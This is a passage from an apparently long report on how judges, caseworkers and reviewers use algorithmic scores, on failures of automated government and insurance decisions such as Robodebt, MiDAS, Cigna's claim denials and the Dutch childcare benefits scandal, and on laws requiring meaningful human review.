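At the first border, the gap grew by 6.2 points. But the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some of them may have been hearing it for the first time. The second border helps to measure this effect, because only the risk level differs there. At that border, the gap before the law was already 80% as large as it was afterwards, which suggests that judges had been using the level in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the cases in which they hadn't, Albright attributes between 4.6 and 6.2 points of the growth at the first border to the recommendation itself. That is a 30% to 40% increase on the 16% of people just above the border who got release without money bail.

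The recommendation affected even people whose low risk was so obvious that the judge could hardly have learned anything new from the label "low risk". Among those facing a minor charge with no points on their score, release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

Albright's explanation is that judges follow recommendations to avoid blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, people can see the mistake, but they can't see when a jailed person would have done no harm. A judge who follows a recommendation can point to the legislature that wrote it. The results fit this explanation but don't test it directly. Judges may also have followed the recommendations out of respect for the law, or because departing from them took a little more effort.

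Judges' behaviour around elections supports the blame theory. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions soon returned to normal, and misconduct rates changed little. The algorithm can't have become more informative for only those few weeks, so the judges were probably protecting themselves from blame.

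The Kentucky recommendation may also have widened the gap between black and white defendants. In an earlier version of the study, Albright (2024) estimated that it raised the rate of release without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for black defendants. Before the law, black and white defendants with the same scores had fared about equally well. Most of the new gap came from differences between judges, because those who saw more black defendants changed their decisions less. When Albright allowed each judge to respond differently, the gap shrank by about three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant. The main text of the 2025 version omits this analysis, so it is less secure than the overall effect.

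### Sentencing in Virginia

Since 2002, Virginia has scored people convicted of drug, theft and fraud offences if its guidelines recommend jail or prison for them. Those with low scores get a recommendation for "diversion", which means probation or a shorter term in jail. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared people just on either side of the threshold, who were otherwise alike. Those who narrowly missed the recommendation were 6 percentage points more likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% longer. The score influenced judges, but they granted diversion in only 44% of the cases where it was recommended, and in 16% of the cases where it was not.

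Young people benefited most from these departures. At the same score and recommended sentence, judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert defendants under 23 than older ones. They were also more lenient towards women and unemployed people. Among defendants with high scores, judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to divert black defendants than white ones.

Being under 30 adds 13 points to a defendant's risk score, while five or more earlier terms in jail or prison add only 9. But judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, because young people are less mature and may grow out of crime. A judge who keeps a 20-year-old out of prison may agree that the risk is high and still think prison is wrong, so departing from the score in sentencing may not be a mistake. In the bail study, a bad prediction was a mistake because the law allowed judges to consider only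 risk.

Stevenson and Doleac estimate that if judges had always followed the recommendations, young defendants' chance of being locked up, relative to older ones, would have risen by 15 percentage points. It actually rose by 4 points.

The score didn't achieve what its designers hoped. Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants who were and weren't eligible for scoring, before and after the state introduced it. The share of eligible defendants who were locked up didn't change, and they found no reliable evidence that fewer reoffended. The published version (2024) also reports no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration.

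Over time, judges appeared to use the score less. Stevenson and Doleac take this as a sign that judges didn't find it useful, and the judges may have been right. Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023) reports an AUC of 0.579 for the score, not much better than guessing. In a separate survey, only half of Virginia's judges said they always or almost always considered the score.

The availability of alternative programmes in a community can also influence whether judges use the score, according to *Risk and Resources*, a study based on 24 interviews in Virginia. A judge in a county with no drug treatment programme may agree that a defendant is low risk but have few options other than jail.

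Virginia has a second score, for sex offenders, which can only raise the maximum recommended sentence. But sentences for rape fell by about 24% after it was introduced. Stevenson and Doleac think a low score let judges be lenient with less risk of blame, since several judges had told them that releasing someone who reoffends is worse for a judge than jailing someone who wouldn't have reoffended. Albright gives the same explanation for Kentucky.

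### A child-welfare hotline

The best evidence in favour of human discretion comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone phones the county's hotline to report that a child may be in danger, staff decide whether to send an investigator. Since 2016, they have seen a score from 1 to 20 that uses the family's records in county databases to estimate the risk to the child. Staff are supposed to send an investigator for the highest scores unless a supervisor agrees otherwise.

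A technical fault caused the system to miscalculate some of these scores, and the staff didn't know. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, worked out what the system should have shown and compared it with what staff saw. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Hardly any other study of everyday use tests this so cleanly, because researchers seldom know which individual scores are wrong.

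The study counted a score as wrong if it differed from what the working system would have shown, and even that score is only an estimate of a child's risk. The results show that staff did not copy whatever score appeared on the screen, but not that they predicted better than a working algorithm would have.

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) examined four years of decisions at the same hotline. Relying on the score alone would have produced a 20-percentage-point gap between the shares of black and white children whose cases led to an investigation. With staff deciding, the gap was 9 points. In interviews, staff said they looked at the whole situation and adjusted for what they saw as the score's limitations.

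A smaller racial gap could mean that staff spared black families needless investigations, or that they missed some children who were in danger. The findings on accuracy were more mixed than those on race, and the county learns less about families it doesn't investigate.

### Police officers who rarely disagree

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man reported for violence against his partner or former partner will attack her again. An officer answers a standard set of questions, and the software assigns one of five risk levels, which determines how much protection the woman gets. Officers can raise the level but not lower it. The Éticas Foundation, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, reported in *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) that officers kept the computed level in about 95% of cases.

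That figure is consistent with automation bias, but it would also be high if the system were usually right. It also counts officers who thought the level was too high as accepting it, because the system does not let them lower it. To find out whether officers are checking properly, researchers would need to know how often women were attacked after an officer left a low level unchanged, and whether officers raised levels in the right cases.

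### Why the findings differ

Extra information helps reviewers only if they can tell which parts of it matter. Hotline staff heard the caller's allegation, while the score relied on past records, so they had good reason to doubt a low score when a caller described a serious injury to a child. The bail judges also had extra information, but much of it was of little use, and most judges gave weight to the wrong parts.

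Incentives affect the direction in which officials override a score. A judge who fears bad publicity will tend to follow advice to detain, and to follow advice to release only if someone else will share the blame. An officer who lowered a woman's protection level just before an attack would face the same risk of blame, but VioGén's rules don't let officers lower it. Hotline staff can make a serious mistake by leaving a child in danger or by sending investigators to a family that did nothing wrong, but the first is more likely to reach the newspapers.

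Workload probably matters too, though none of these studies varied it. Bail hearings in the mid-Atlantic city took less than five minutes, and Kentucky judges decided by phone in a few minutes. An official in a hurry can accept the score or rely on whatever stands out in the file, such as a missing telephone number.

Few of these officials get useful feedback. A judge who hears that a released defendant committed a violent crime learns to be stricter, but doesn't learn which defendants to be stricter with. Angelova and colleagues suggest regularly telling judges about the defendants they released who went on to miss court or face a new arrest, including facts about them that the algorithm doesn't use. Judges would also need to hear about the defendants who caused no trouble, because a fact that is common among those who did may be just as common among the rest.

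## Failures of automated decisions in government and insurance

The judges and hotline staff in those studies could reject a score, and often did. Some government agencies and at least one large insurer have instead let software make decisions, or have asked staff to approve its decisions with little chance to change them.

### How Robodebt invented debts

Robodebt was an Australian scheme to recover welfare payments from people who had supposedly under-reported their wages, and it ran from its first pilots in 2015 until 2019. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), investigated how it worked and why nobody stopped it. Before Robodebt, the Department of Human Services already compared the wages benefit recipients declared with those employers reported to the tax office. According to the inquiry's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), staff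 treated a mismatch as a reason to look into a case. They picked about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year and contacted the recipients. If that didn't explain the difference, they asked the employer for details of the payments.

Under Robodebt, the software treated the mismatch as evidence of a debt unless the recipient could explain it. It spread the wages the employer had reported evenly across the fortnights in the employment period, which was often the whole financial year. If the average was too high for the benefit the person had received in a fortnight, the software calculated an overpayment. But the law based benefits on what people actually earned in each fortnight.

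Suppose a single worker without children earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and receives Newstart, Australia's main unemployment payment in 2016. Under that year's rates in Services Australia's *A guide to Australian Government payments*, someone with no earnings received $527.60 a fortnight. The payment fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned between $104 and $254 a fortnight, and by 60 cents for each dollar above that.

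| | What happened | What the software assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Wages per fortnight, first 13 fortnights | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Wages per fortnight, last 13 fortnights | $0 | $1,000 |
| Newstart due per fortnight, last 13 fortnights | $527.60 | $5.00 |
| Total overpayment | $0 | $6,793.80 |

At an income of $1,000 a fortnight, the reduction is 0.5 × $150 + 0.6 × $746, or $522.60, which leaves $5. Over 13 fortnights, the software would calculate a false debt of $6,793.80 for someone who had reported everything correctly. The department could then add a 10% penalty, bringing the total to $7,473.18.

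A person who earned $1,000 every fortnight and hid it would have the same annual total of $26,000, so the tax data alone can't distinguish the two. Averaging gives the right answer only for people with steady wages. Peter Whiteford, an expert witness at the inquiry, wrote on the website Austaxpolicy that the share of recipients with earnings whose incomes were stable over a financial year was below 3% for youth payments, about 5% for Newstart and between 5% and 10% for parents' payments. More than 80% of those with variable incomes had periods when their income differed from their average by over $200 a fortnight.

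### Why nobody stopped it

*The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (AIhub, 2023) quotes the Royal Commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" during Robodebt's online phase. The department relied on recipients to find the mistakes, which meant logging on and producing evidence of what they had earned up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Staff left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters to steer people online.

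Many recipients never saw the letters. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% contacted the department. Others correctly confirmed the annual figure without knowing that the software would average it to calculate a debt. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

Deanna Amato was one of the people who didn't respond. Victoria Legal Aid, which represented her, says the agency sent eight letters to an old address. She learned of her $2,754 debt only when the agency took her tax refund. After she went to court, the agency asked her former employer and her bank for her actual earnings and found that it had overpaid her by $1.48.

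Having staff process the cases would not alone have prevented this. The department ran a manual version of the scheme in 2015 and still raised debts from the tax data when people failed to respond. Staff would also have had to stop treating an average as proof. Lawyers at another department, the Department of Social Services, had warned in 2014 that averaging might conflict with the law.

Bodies outside the department also failed to stop the scheme. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, examined it in 2017 and concluded that it followed the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation, and that another official had intentionally misled colleagues in a different department while they were preparing the proposal for ministers in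 2015.

The few people who challenged the department's decisions at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal fared better. Several tribunal members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department recalculated the debts in those cases but went on averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal didn't publish these rulings, which made them easier to ignore.

In September 2019, the government's chief legal adviser said that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The government conceded Amato's case that November. It later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of nearly $2,000 each, and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts.

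### Fraud findings in Michigan

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to identify suspected fraud, decide whether people had committed it, and set penalties, often without any staff involvement. According to the Associated Press (2017), a first review of 22,427 cases found that 93% of the fraud findings the software had made alone were wrong. The state then reviewed every case in which the claimant had not appealed. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final figures.

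| How the agency had reached the finding | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The table shows that investigators left many errors in place. It doesn't prove that they halved the error rate, because the cases sent to them may have differed from the rest.

*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), a progress report by Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency, helps explain why. By then, the agency had reviewed 14,454 of the cases with some staff involvement and reversed 6,872 of them. In 72% of the reversals, it had originally averaged the claimant's wages over a whole quarter. If someone earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other eight, averaging makes it look as if they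 earned $500 in every week of unemployment. Reversals involving averaging made up about a third of the reviewed cases, even though staff had been involved in all of them.

Other reversals came from missing information. In 15% of them, the agency contacted the claimant and learned something new, and in 7.5% the evidence had arrived after the decision. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that, because of a data import fault, MiDAS also often accused people without all the information it needed.

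Most of the people whose fraud findings the agency reversed in its final review had received money they weren't entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud. MiDAS had correctly identified the overpayments but wrongly treated them as dishonest, much as Rotterdam's "yes fraud" label included people who had misread a form. Where the agency had averaged wages, it reversed the finding unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown. Employers often failed to do so, and some of those claimants may have worked while claiming.

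The agency stopped making fraud findings by software alone in August 2015, and said in 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million. It could have avoided many of the mistakes by first asking claimants to explain, since wage records can show an overpayment but seldom show what the claimant intended.

### Reviewers without time or authority

Requiring a person to approve every decision does not guarantee real review. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PXDX, a system used by the American health insurer Cigna. The software flagged claims for treatments that Cigna did not accept for the patient's diagnosis. A company doctor then rejected the claims on medical grounds, without having to open the patients' files.

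*Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, in Becker's Payer Issues, quotes a former Cigna doctor as saying, "We literally click and submit." Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied roughly 60,000 in a single month.

Cigna replied that it uses the technology to verify billing codes on common, low-cost procedures and to pay doctors faster, according to The Hospitalist's report on a lawsuit by two Cigna members. This is a reasonable defence of automating the coding check, since software can compare two codes reliably, but a weaker one of denials on medical grounds, because a doctor may need to know why the patient had the treatment. A doctor's signature also suggests to patients that someone has considered their case.

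The 1.2 seconds don't show how many denials were wrong. ProPublica later reported on the plans Cigna runs under Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. Patients in those plans appealed about one in five refusals to approve a procedure in advance, and about 80% of those appeals succeeded. Of every 100 refusals, about 16 were overturned, 4 were upheld and 80 were not appealed. If every successful appeal corrected an error, the share of wrong refusals could be from about 16% to 96%. These refusals also came before treatment, whereas PXDX dealt with bills for treatment that patients had already received.

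A reviewer with plenty of time may still lack the authority to change a decision. According to an opinion piece in The New Daily (2026), neither the department's own reviewers nor the tribunal can change the result in some newer Australian systems. They can only order a new assessment by the same software. That would help if the first assessment used a wrong date of birth, which someone could correct, but if the software's rule is wrong, the second result will be wrong too. Ordering another calculation is not enough to count as human review, because the reviewer can't change the outcome.

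### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authorities used a model to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of containing errors. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the model as a self-learning algorithm, meaning that it could change how it worked based on experience, without a programmer specifying the changes. One of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. DutchNews.nl's *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021) reports Amnesty's argument that this gave applicants of other nationalities higher risk scores and amounted to racial profiling.

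A self-learning model can make an existing bias worse. Suppose 5% of applications contain errors regardless of the applicant's nationality, but officials check 10% of Dutch applications and 30% of the others. They will find errors in 0.5% of all Dutch applications and 1.5% of the others. A model that treats unchecked applications as correct will rate non-Dutch applicants as three times as risky and send more of their applications for checking. Removing nationality from the model might not solve the problem, because other data, such as postcodes, can correlate with it.

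Dutch officials manually reviewed the applications that the model scored as high risk. But according to Amnesty, they weren't told why an application had received a high score, so they had no way to judge whether the score was right. A reviewer who knew that citizenship had raised the score could have discounted it. British staff who check requests for benefit advances don't see the reasons either, and unlike the Dutch officials, they don't know that a model selected the request.

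The Dutch authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers, most of them from low-income families, of childcare benefit fraud, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). People from ethnic minorities were disproportionately affected, and the scandal brought down the government. Amnesty's *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021) describes the scoring model as a small but important part of the scandal. A high score could start an investigation, but officials decided how to treat the families afterwards.

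### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam set out to avoid these mistakes with Smart Check, its model for new welfare applications. The city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register lists 15 data points, far fewer than Rotterdam's 315. According to the entry, an employee checks the applications the model selects. Before using the model, the city tested it for bias, found some, and revised it.

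The revised model was still biased in the pilot on real applications, including against women, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's description of an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw*. The city found the system neither fair nor effective, according to the Pulitzer Center's account of the same investigation. The city abandoned the project.

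The correction may have failed partly because the training files contained a much larger share of suspicious cases than the city normally found. A model adjusted to treat groups equally in one population may not do so in another, because the differences between groups can change. An agency that corrects a model for bias therefore needs to measure the bias again on live cases.

Smart Check's employees could clear an applicant whom the model had wrongly selected. But like the British staff who check advances one request at a time, they could hardly have noticed that the model was selecting too many women. The city found the problem by comparing results across groups during the pilot, so it could stop before using the model more widely.

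### Wrong rules need a different remedy from weak predictions

Robodebt was "a system of business rules", according to the inquiry's description quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. It did not predict what anyone would do, and payslips could establish what a person had earned in each fortnight. The Dutch models, by contrast, estimated whether a person's file was worth checking based on how much the person resembled earlier applicants. Even a well-built model of that kind will select many people who have done nothing wrong, especially if wrongdoing is rare.

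| Case | Question to settle | Evidence that would help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | What did the person earn in each fortnight? | Payslips or the employer's records |
| MiDAS | Did the person work while claiming, and did they mean to deceive? | Weekly wage records and the person's explanation |
| Cigna | Did the patient need the treatment? | The patient's medical file |
| Dutch childcare benefit | Is this application correct? | The family's documents |
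| Smart Check | Does this application need investigation? | A check by someone who doesn't assume that it does |

An agency can find a wrong rule by testing it on a few cases and then correct it for everyone. If the Australian department had obtained payslips for 20 randomly chosen recipients with earnings, it would probably have found that about 19 of them had uneven incomes. A lawyer could have rejected the rule without looking at any files. Reviewing hundreds of thousands of debts one by one would have been a slow way to find the mistake, and reviewers who accepted income averaging would have missed it.

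The Royal Commission recommended that agencies publish their business rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them, and that the government consider giving a body the power to audit automated decisions. It also recommended a clear way for people to seek review. In 2018, a former tribunal member's published criticism of averaging helped persuade officials to ask outside solicitors for advice. The solicitors' draft said averaging was not permissible, but the officials never had the advice finalised and did not act on it.

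Publishing a predictive model is useful because it would reveal inputs such as citizenship. But an expert can't tell whether a model is accurate just by reading it. To find out, the agency using it has to compare the model's selections with a random sample of other cases, measure precision and errors for each group, and repeat the test as the population changes. Because the model will still make some wrong selections, the agency should avoid penalising anyone until someone has established the facts.

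### What case reports can't show

These cases became known because they went badly, so they are little help in estimating how often automated decisions fail. Five scandals would get much the same news coverage whether 10 agencies used such systems or 1,000. According to The Parliament Magazine's *What can the EU learn from the Dutch algorithm scandal?*, public agencies in Denmark, France, Spain and Serbia also use algorithms to look for benefit fraud, and these appear to flag certain groups disproportionately. The reported problems are a reason to test those algorithms.

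The reports also don't show how many mistakes staff made before automation. The Australian inquiry describes a more careful manual process but gives no error rate for it. The clearest advantage of the manual process was its smaller scale. Staff used to review about 20,000 files a year, while Robodebt at its height sent 20,000 notices a week. Even if the two processes had been equally inaccurate, Robodebt at that rate would have harmed about 50 times as many people in a year.

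Michigan's appeals provide limited evidence about the accuracy of decisions made by staff. In the year to September 2016, mostly after the software had stopped making fraud findings alone, judges reversed or changed the agency's decision in 41% of all appeals. The error rate among all decisions was probably lower, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal and appellants often present new evidence at the hearing.

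Robodebt wasn't Australia's only mistake involving averaged pay. Until December 2020, the agency commonly used "income apportionment", which Services Australia's *Information about income apportionment* describes as dividing a person's pay evenly across two or more benefit fortnights when the payslip didn't show which days they had worked. If a payslip for two weeks showed $700, all earned in the first week, and a new benefit fortnight started in the second, apportionment would put $350 in the wrong fortnight. Parliament of Australia's *Miscalculation* explains that the agency used the method in situations where the law did not allow it.

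Internal papers published on the website Right to Know describe a check of 430 debts related to wages, of which 333, or 77%, involved apportionment. Only 63 files contained enough evidence to recalculate the debt. Nine of the first 16 recalculations reduced the debt, by about $352 or 16% on average, much less than the error in Amato's case. Staff reported spending about an hour and ten minutes investigating each debt and three hours and forty minutes recalculating it. At that pace, 20,000 debts would take about 57 full-time employees a year.

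To learn whether automation made decisions worse, an agency would need to randomly assign cases to the automated or manual process, then have specialists determine the correct answer in both groups. It would also have to account for the time that careful work takes, since a manual process that takes five hours per file can reach far fewer people who really were overpaid.

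## Legal duties of human review and the reasons given for them

Careful review takes staff time, so an organisation that automates to save money has little reason to pay for it. Several governments therefore legally require human review of some decisions. The rules differ on which decisions need review, whether it happens before or after the decision, and what the reviewer has to do.

### The European rule against fully automated decisions

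Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), officially *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), people have the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented.

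An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. When a law authorises the decision, Article 22 requires only that the law contain "suitable measures" to protect people. Benefit agencies usually act under a statute, so a claimant's right to a human may depend on national legislation. A separate directive allows the police and criminal courts to make fully automated decisions only where a law authorises them.

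Lawyers used to disagree about whether Article 22 was a prohibition or a right that people had to invoke. If it were only a right, a lender could refuse applicants automatically until one of them objected. Mike's *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (2026) explains that the EU's highest court, the CJEU, ruled that it is a prohibition. An organisation now breaks the law by automating a significant decision without an exemption, even if nobody complains.

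The CJEU settled the question in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that estimates how likely people are to pay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. An applicant refused by a lender asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the details as a trade secret.

SCHUFA argued that the lender made the decision and that SCHUFA only supplied a number. The National Law Review reports that the court rejected this argument and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused applicants whose scores were too low. If only the lender's step had counted, applicants could have received no explanation from anyone, because the lender didn't know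 how the score was calculated and SCHUFA would not have counted as making a decision.

A bank therefore can't avoid Article 22 just by having an employee sign each refusal. But the court gave no figure for how much reliance on a score is too much, and how often an employee agrees with the score doesn't show how much they relied on it. An employee who refuses 98 of every 100 low scorers may be copying the score, or may have checked each file and found that the score was usually right.

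In 2025 the same court ruled on the case of a customer whom an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. According to NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores*, the court held that the customer was entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles behind the result, because people need one to use their rights to human intervention and to contest the decision. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. The German blog datenschutz notizen reports that Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 in September 2025 for giving boilerplate answers to credit card applicants whom software had rejected without human intervention.

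### The fine against Uber

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over software that had blocked drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. The law firm Hunton's *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers* (2026) traces the case to complaints by 171 drivers in France. The French regulator CNIL explains in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the software temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and temporarily suspended or permanently removed drivers with poor customer ratings. The Dutch authority found that there was no human intervention in decisions that stopped drivers from earning.

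Uber has appealed. In Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent removals. It adds that in 2021 only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings.

The part about temporary suspensions matters most for other organisations, because many of them stop a payment or block an account before anyone reviews the case. If the authority's reasoning is upheld on appeal, the initial block can itself be an unlawful automated decision, because a driver who gets the account back a week later has still lost a week's income.

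### The proposal to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. National governments partly agreed. An April 2026 note from the Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), restores the prohibition but loosens the exemption for contracts.

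The dispute is about the word "necessary". If automating a decision were necessary only when no human could make it, the exemption would cover almost nothing, since a bank employee can always read a loan application. A later draft by the Council of the EU (2026) would let an organisation use software alone even when a human could also have decided. That would make it easier for a lender to automate every refusal, but applicants would still have the right to ask for a person afterwards.

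White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the governments agreed their position on the whole package in October 2026. Negotiations on the final text can't begin until the European Parliament agrees its own position, so for now Article 22 applies as adopted in 2016.

### Oversight under the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, treats many systems that score people as high-risk, including those used for hiring, credit, public benefits and criminal justice. Article 14 requires their makers to design them so that a person can oversee them effectively. That person must be able to understand the system's limitations, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. For systems that identify people remotely, for example from their faces, two people must separately confirm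 a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

A system can be high-risk even if a person formally makes the final decision, according to a National Law Review discussion of the Uber case. Article 14 therefore applies to scores that only advise an official, including some that Article 22 would not cover. Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed these duties for systems of this kind until 2 December 2027.

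Article 14 mainly concerns what the system allows overseers to do. A maker can provide a clear display and an override button, but the official using the system may still accept every recommendation. The Act separately requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

### Britain after the EU

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D, as Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* notes. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made the change. Organisations may now use software alone for significant decisions in many more circumstances, according to the law firm Dechert's *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026), but tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. An organisation that makes a significant decision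 by software alone must tell the person about it, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask.

A decision counts as solely automated in Britain if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in it. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces the law, consulted on draft guidance about this until the end of May 2026. It had examined how some employers used automation in recruitment and found benefits, especially in the early stages, but inconsistent human involvement. It wants employers to check for bias every month and to be cautious about letting a tool make the final decision instead of only analysing candidates' data.

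Under the British rules, most people get human review only if they ask for it. This is cheaper than reviewing every case, but the Robodebt recipients who never saw their letters would not have known to ask.

### American courts and states

The United States has no general federal right to a human decision. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in *State v. Loomis* that judges could consider a COMPAS score at sentencing, provided that the score did not determine the sentence and that the report containing it included a warning about its limitations. The court trusted judges who had read the warning to give the score appropriate weight.

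California will apply a more detailed test from 1 January 2027. Its privacy regulations cover technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making on finance, housing, education, work or healthcare. According to the law firm Taft's *Reminder* (2026), a business can show that a human made the decision only if the reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

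If the reviewer fails any of these conditions, the business has to notify people before using the technology, explain it on request and usually let them opt out. It doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human. A business avoids these duties if its reviewers meet the conditions, which gives it a reason to train them properly but also to exaggerate what they do.

From July 2027, California's "No Robo Bosses Act", signed on 30 September 2026, bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss workers. If they rely on it "primarily", a person must corroborate the result, and the employer must tell the worker that this happened. According to the National Law Review (2026), an employer may not use an output that the reviewer can't corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The law doesn't define "primarily", but once someone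 shows that an employer used such a system, the employer must prove that it didn't rely on it primarily or that it followed the rules.

The reviewer may corroborate the result with the data the system used or with "other relevant" information, such as personnel files or interviews. An employer could therefore comply by having a manager confirm that the worker's ratings were low. That check would catch a calculation error but not a one-star rating that a customer gave to the wrong driver.

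Colorado's SB 26-189, enacted in May 2026, applies from January 2027 to technology that materially influences important decisions about people. Someone who gets an unfavourable decision can ask for "meaningful human review", which the organisation must provide as far as is commercially reasonable. According to the law firm Duane Morris (2026), the law's definition requires the reviewer to have training and the authority to change the decision, consider the relevant primary evidence, understand the main factors behind the technology's output, and not default to that output.

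Rules that the state proposed in August 2026 would go further. Where feasible, the reviewer could not be the person who made the decision or that person's subordinate. The reviewer could not use automated decision-making technology for the review, and would have to finish within 45 days and give reasons specific to the case. To refuse a review, the organisation would have to prove that the review was not commercially reasonable. It would also have to record when each review took place, what evidence the reviewer had, and whether the reviewer overrode the output.

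The state may not be able to enforce this for some time. After the US Justice Department joined a lawsuit against Colorado's earlier AI law, a federal court barred the state's attorney general from acting on violations of either law until 14 days after the court rules on a request to block enforcement. Even then, the attorney general could act only on later violations.

### What each law counts as review

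| Law | When a person has to be involved | What the person has to do or be able to do | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 22 | Before the decision, or on request if an exemption for a contract or consent applies | Intervene; the article gives no further definition | Yes |
| EU, AI Act, Article 14 | While a high-risk system is in use | Understand the output, watch for automation bias, override, stop the system | From December 2027 |
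| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | On request, after a significant decision by software alone | Be meaningfully involved; guidance was still a draft in May 2026 | Yes |
| California, privacy regulations | Before the decision, if the business wants to avoid the duties on automated decisions | Interpret the output, analyse it with other information, have authority to change the decision | From January 2027 |
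| California, No Robo Bosses Act | Before discipline or dismissal | Corroborate the output | From July 2027 |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | On request, after an unfavourable decision | Consider primary evidence, not default to the output, have authority to override | From January 2027, with limits on enforcement |

The cases described earlier show how demanding these definitions are. Cigna's doctors had the authority to approve a claim, but a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on it has not analysed any other information, so the review would fail California's test. Spanish police officers who use VioGén can't lower a woman's risk level, so they have the authority to correct only ratings that are too low. The Australian reviewers who can only order a new calculation would fail wherever the law requires authority to change the outcome.

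European regulators have reached similar conclusions without a statutory definition. Their guidance on Article 22 rules out token review and requires a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. The National Law Review's article on the Uber case also warns that routinely approving a system's recommendations is unlikely to be enough.

Good practice can also fail these tests. British staff who check requests for benefit advances never see the model's score, which protects them from automation bias. A reviewer in Colorado must have enough information to understand the factors behind the output, so hiding the score might break the law there. Colorado's proposed ban on AI assistance also has a drawback, because the law students who checked debt cases in Los Angeles made fewer mistakes with an assistant that pointed them to the evidence.

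None of the laws requires an organisation to show that its reviewers make decisions more accurate. They regulate the reviewer's training, information and authority, on the assumption that better decisions will follow. With the records proposed in Colorado, someone could at least check the timestamps for reviews that lasted only a second, and the overrides to see whether reviewers ever disagreed with the system.

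### Facts that no record contains

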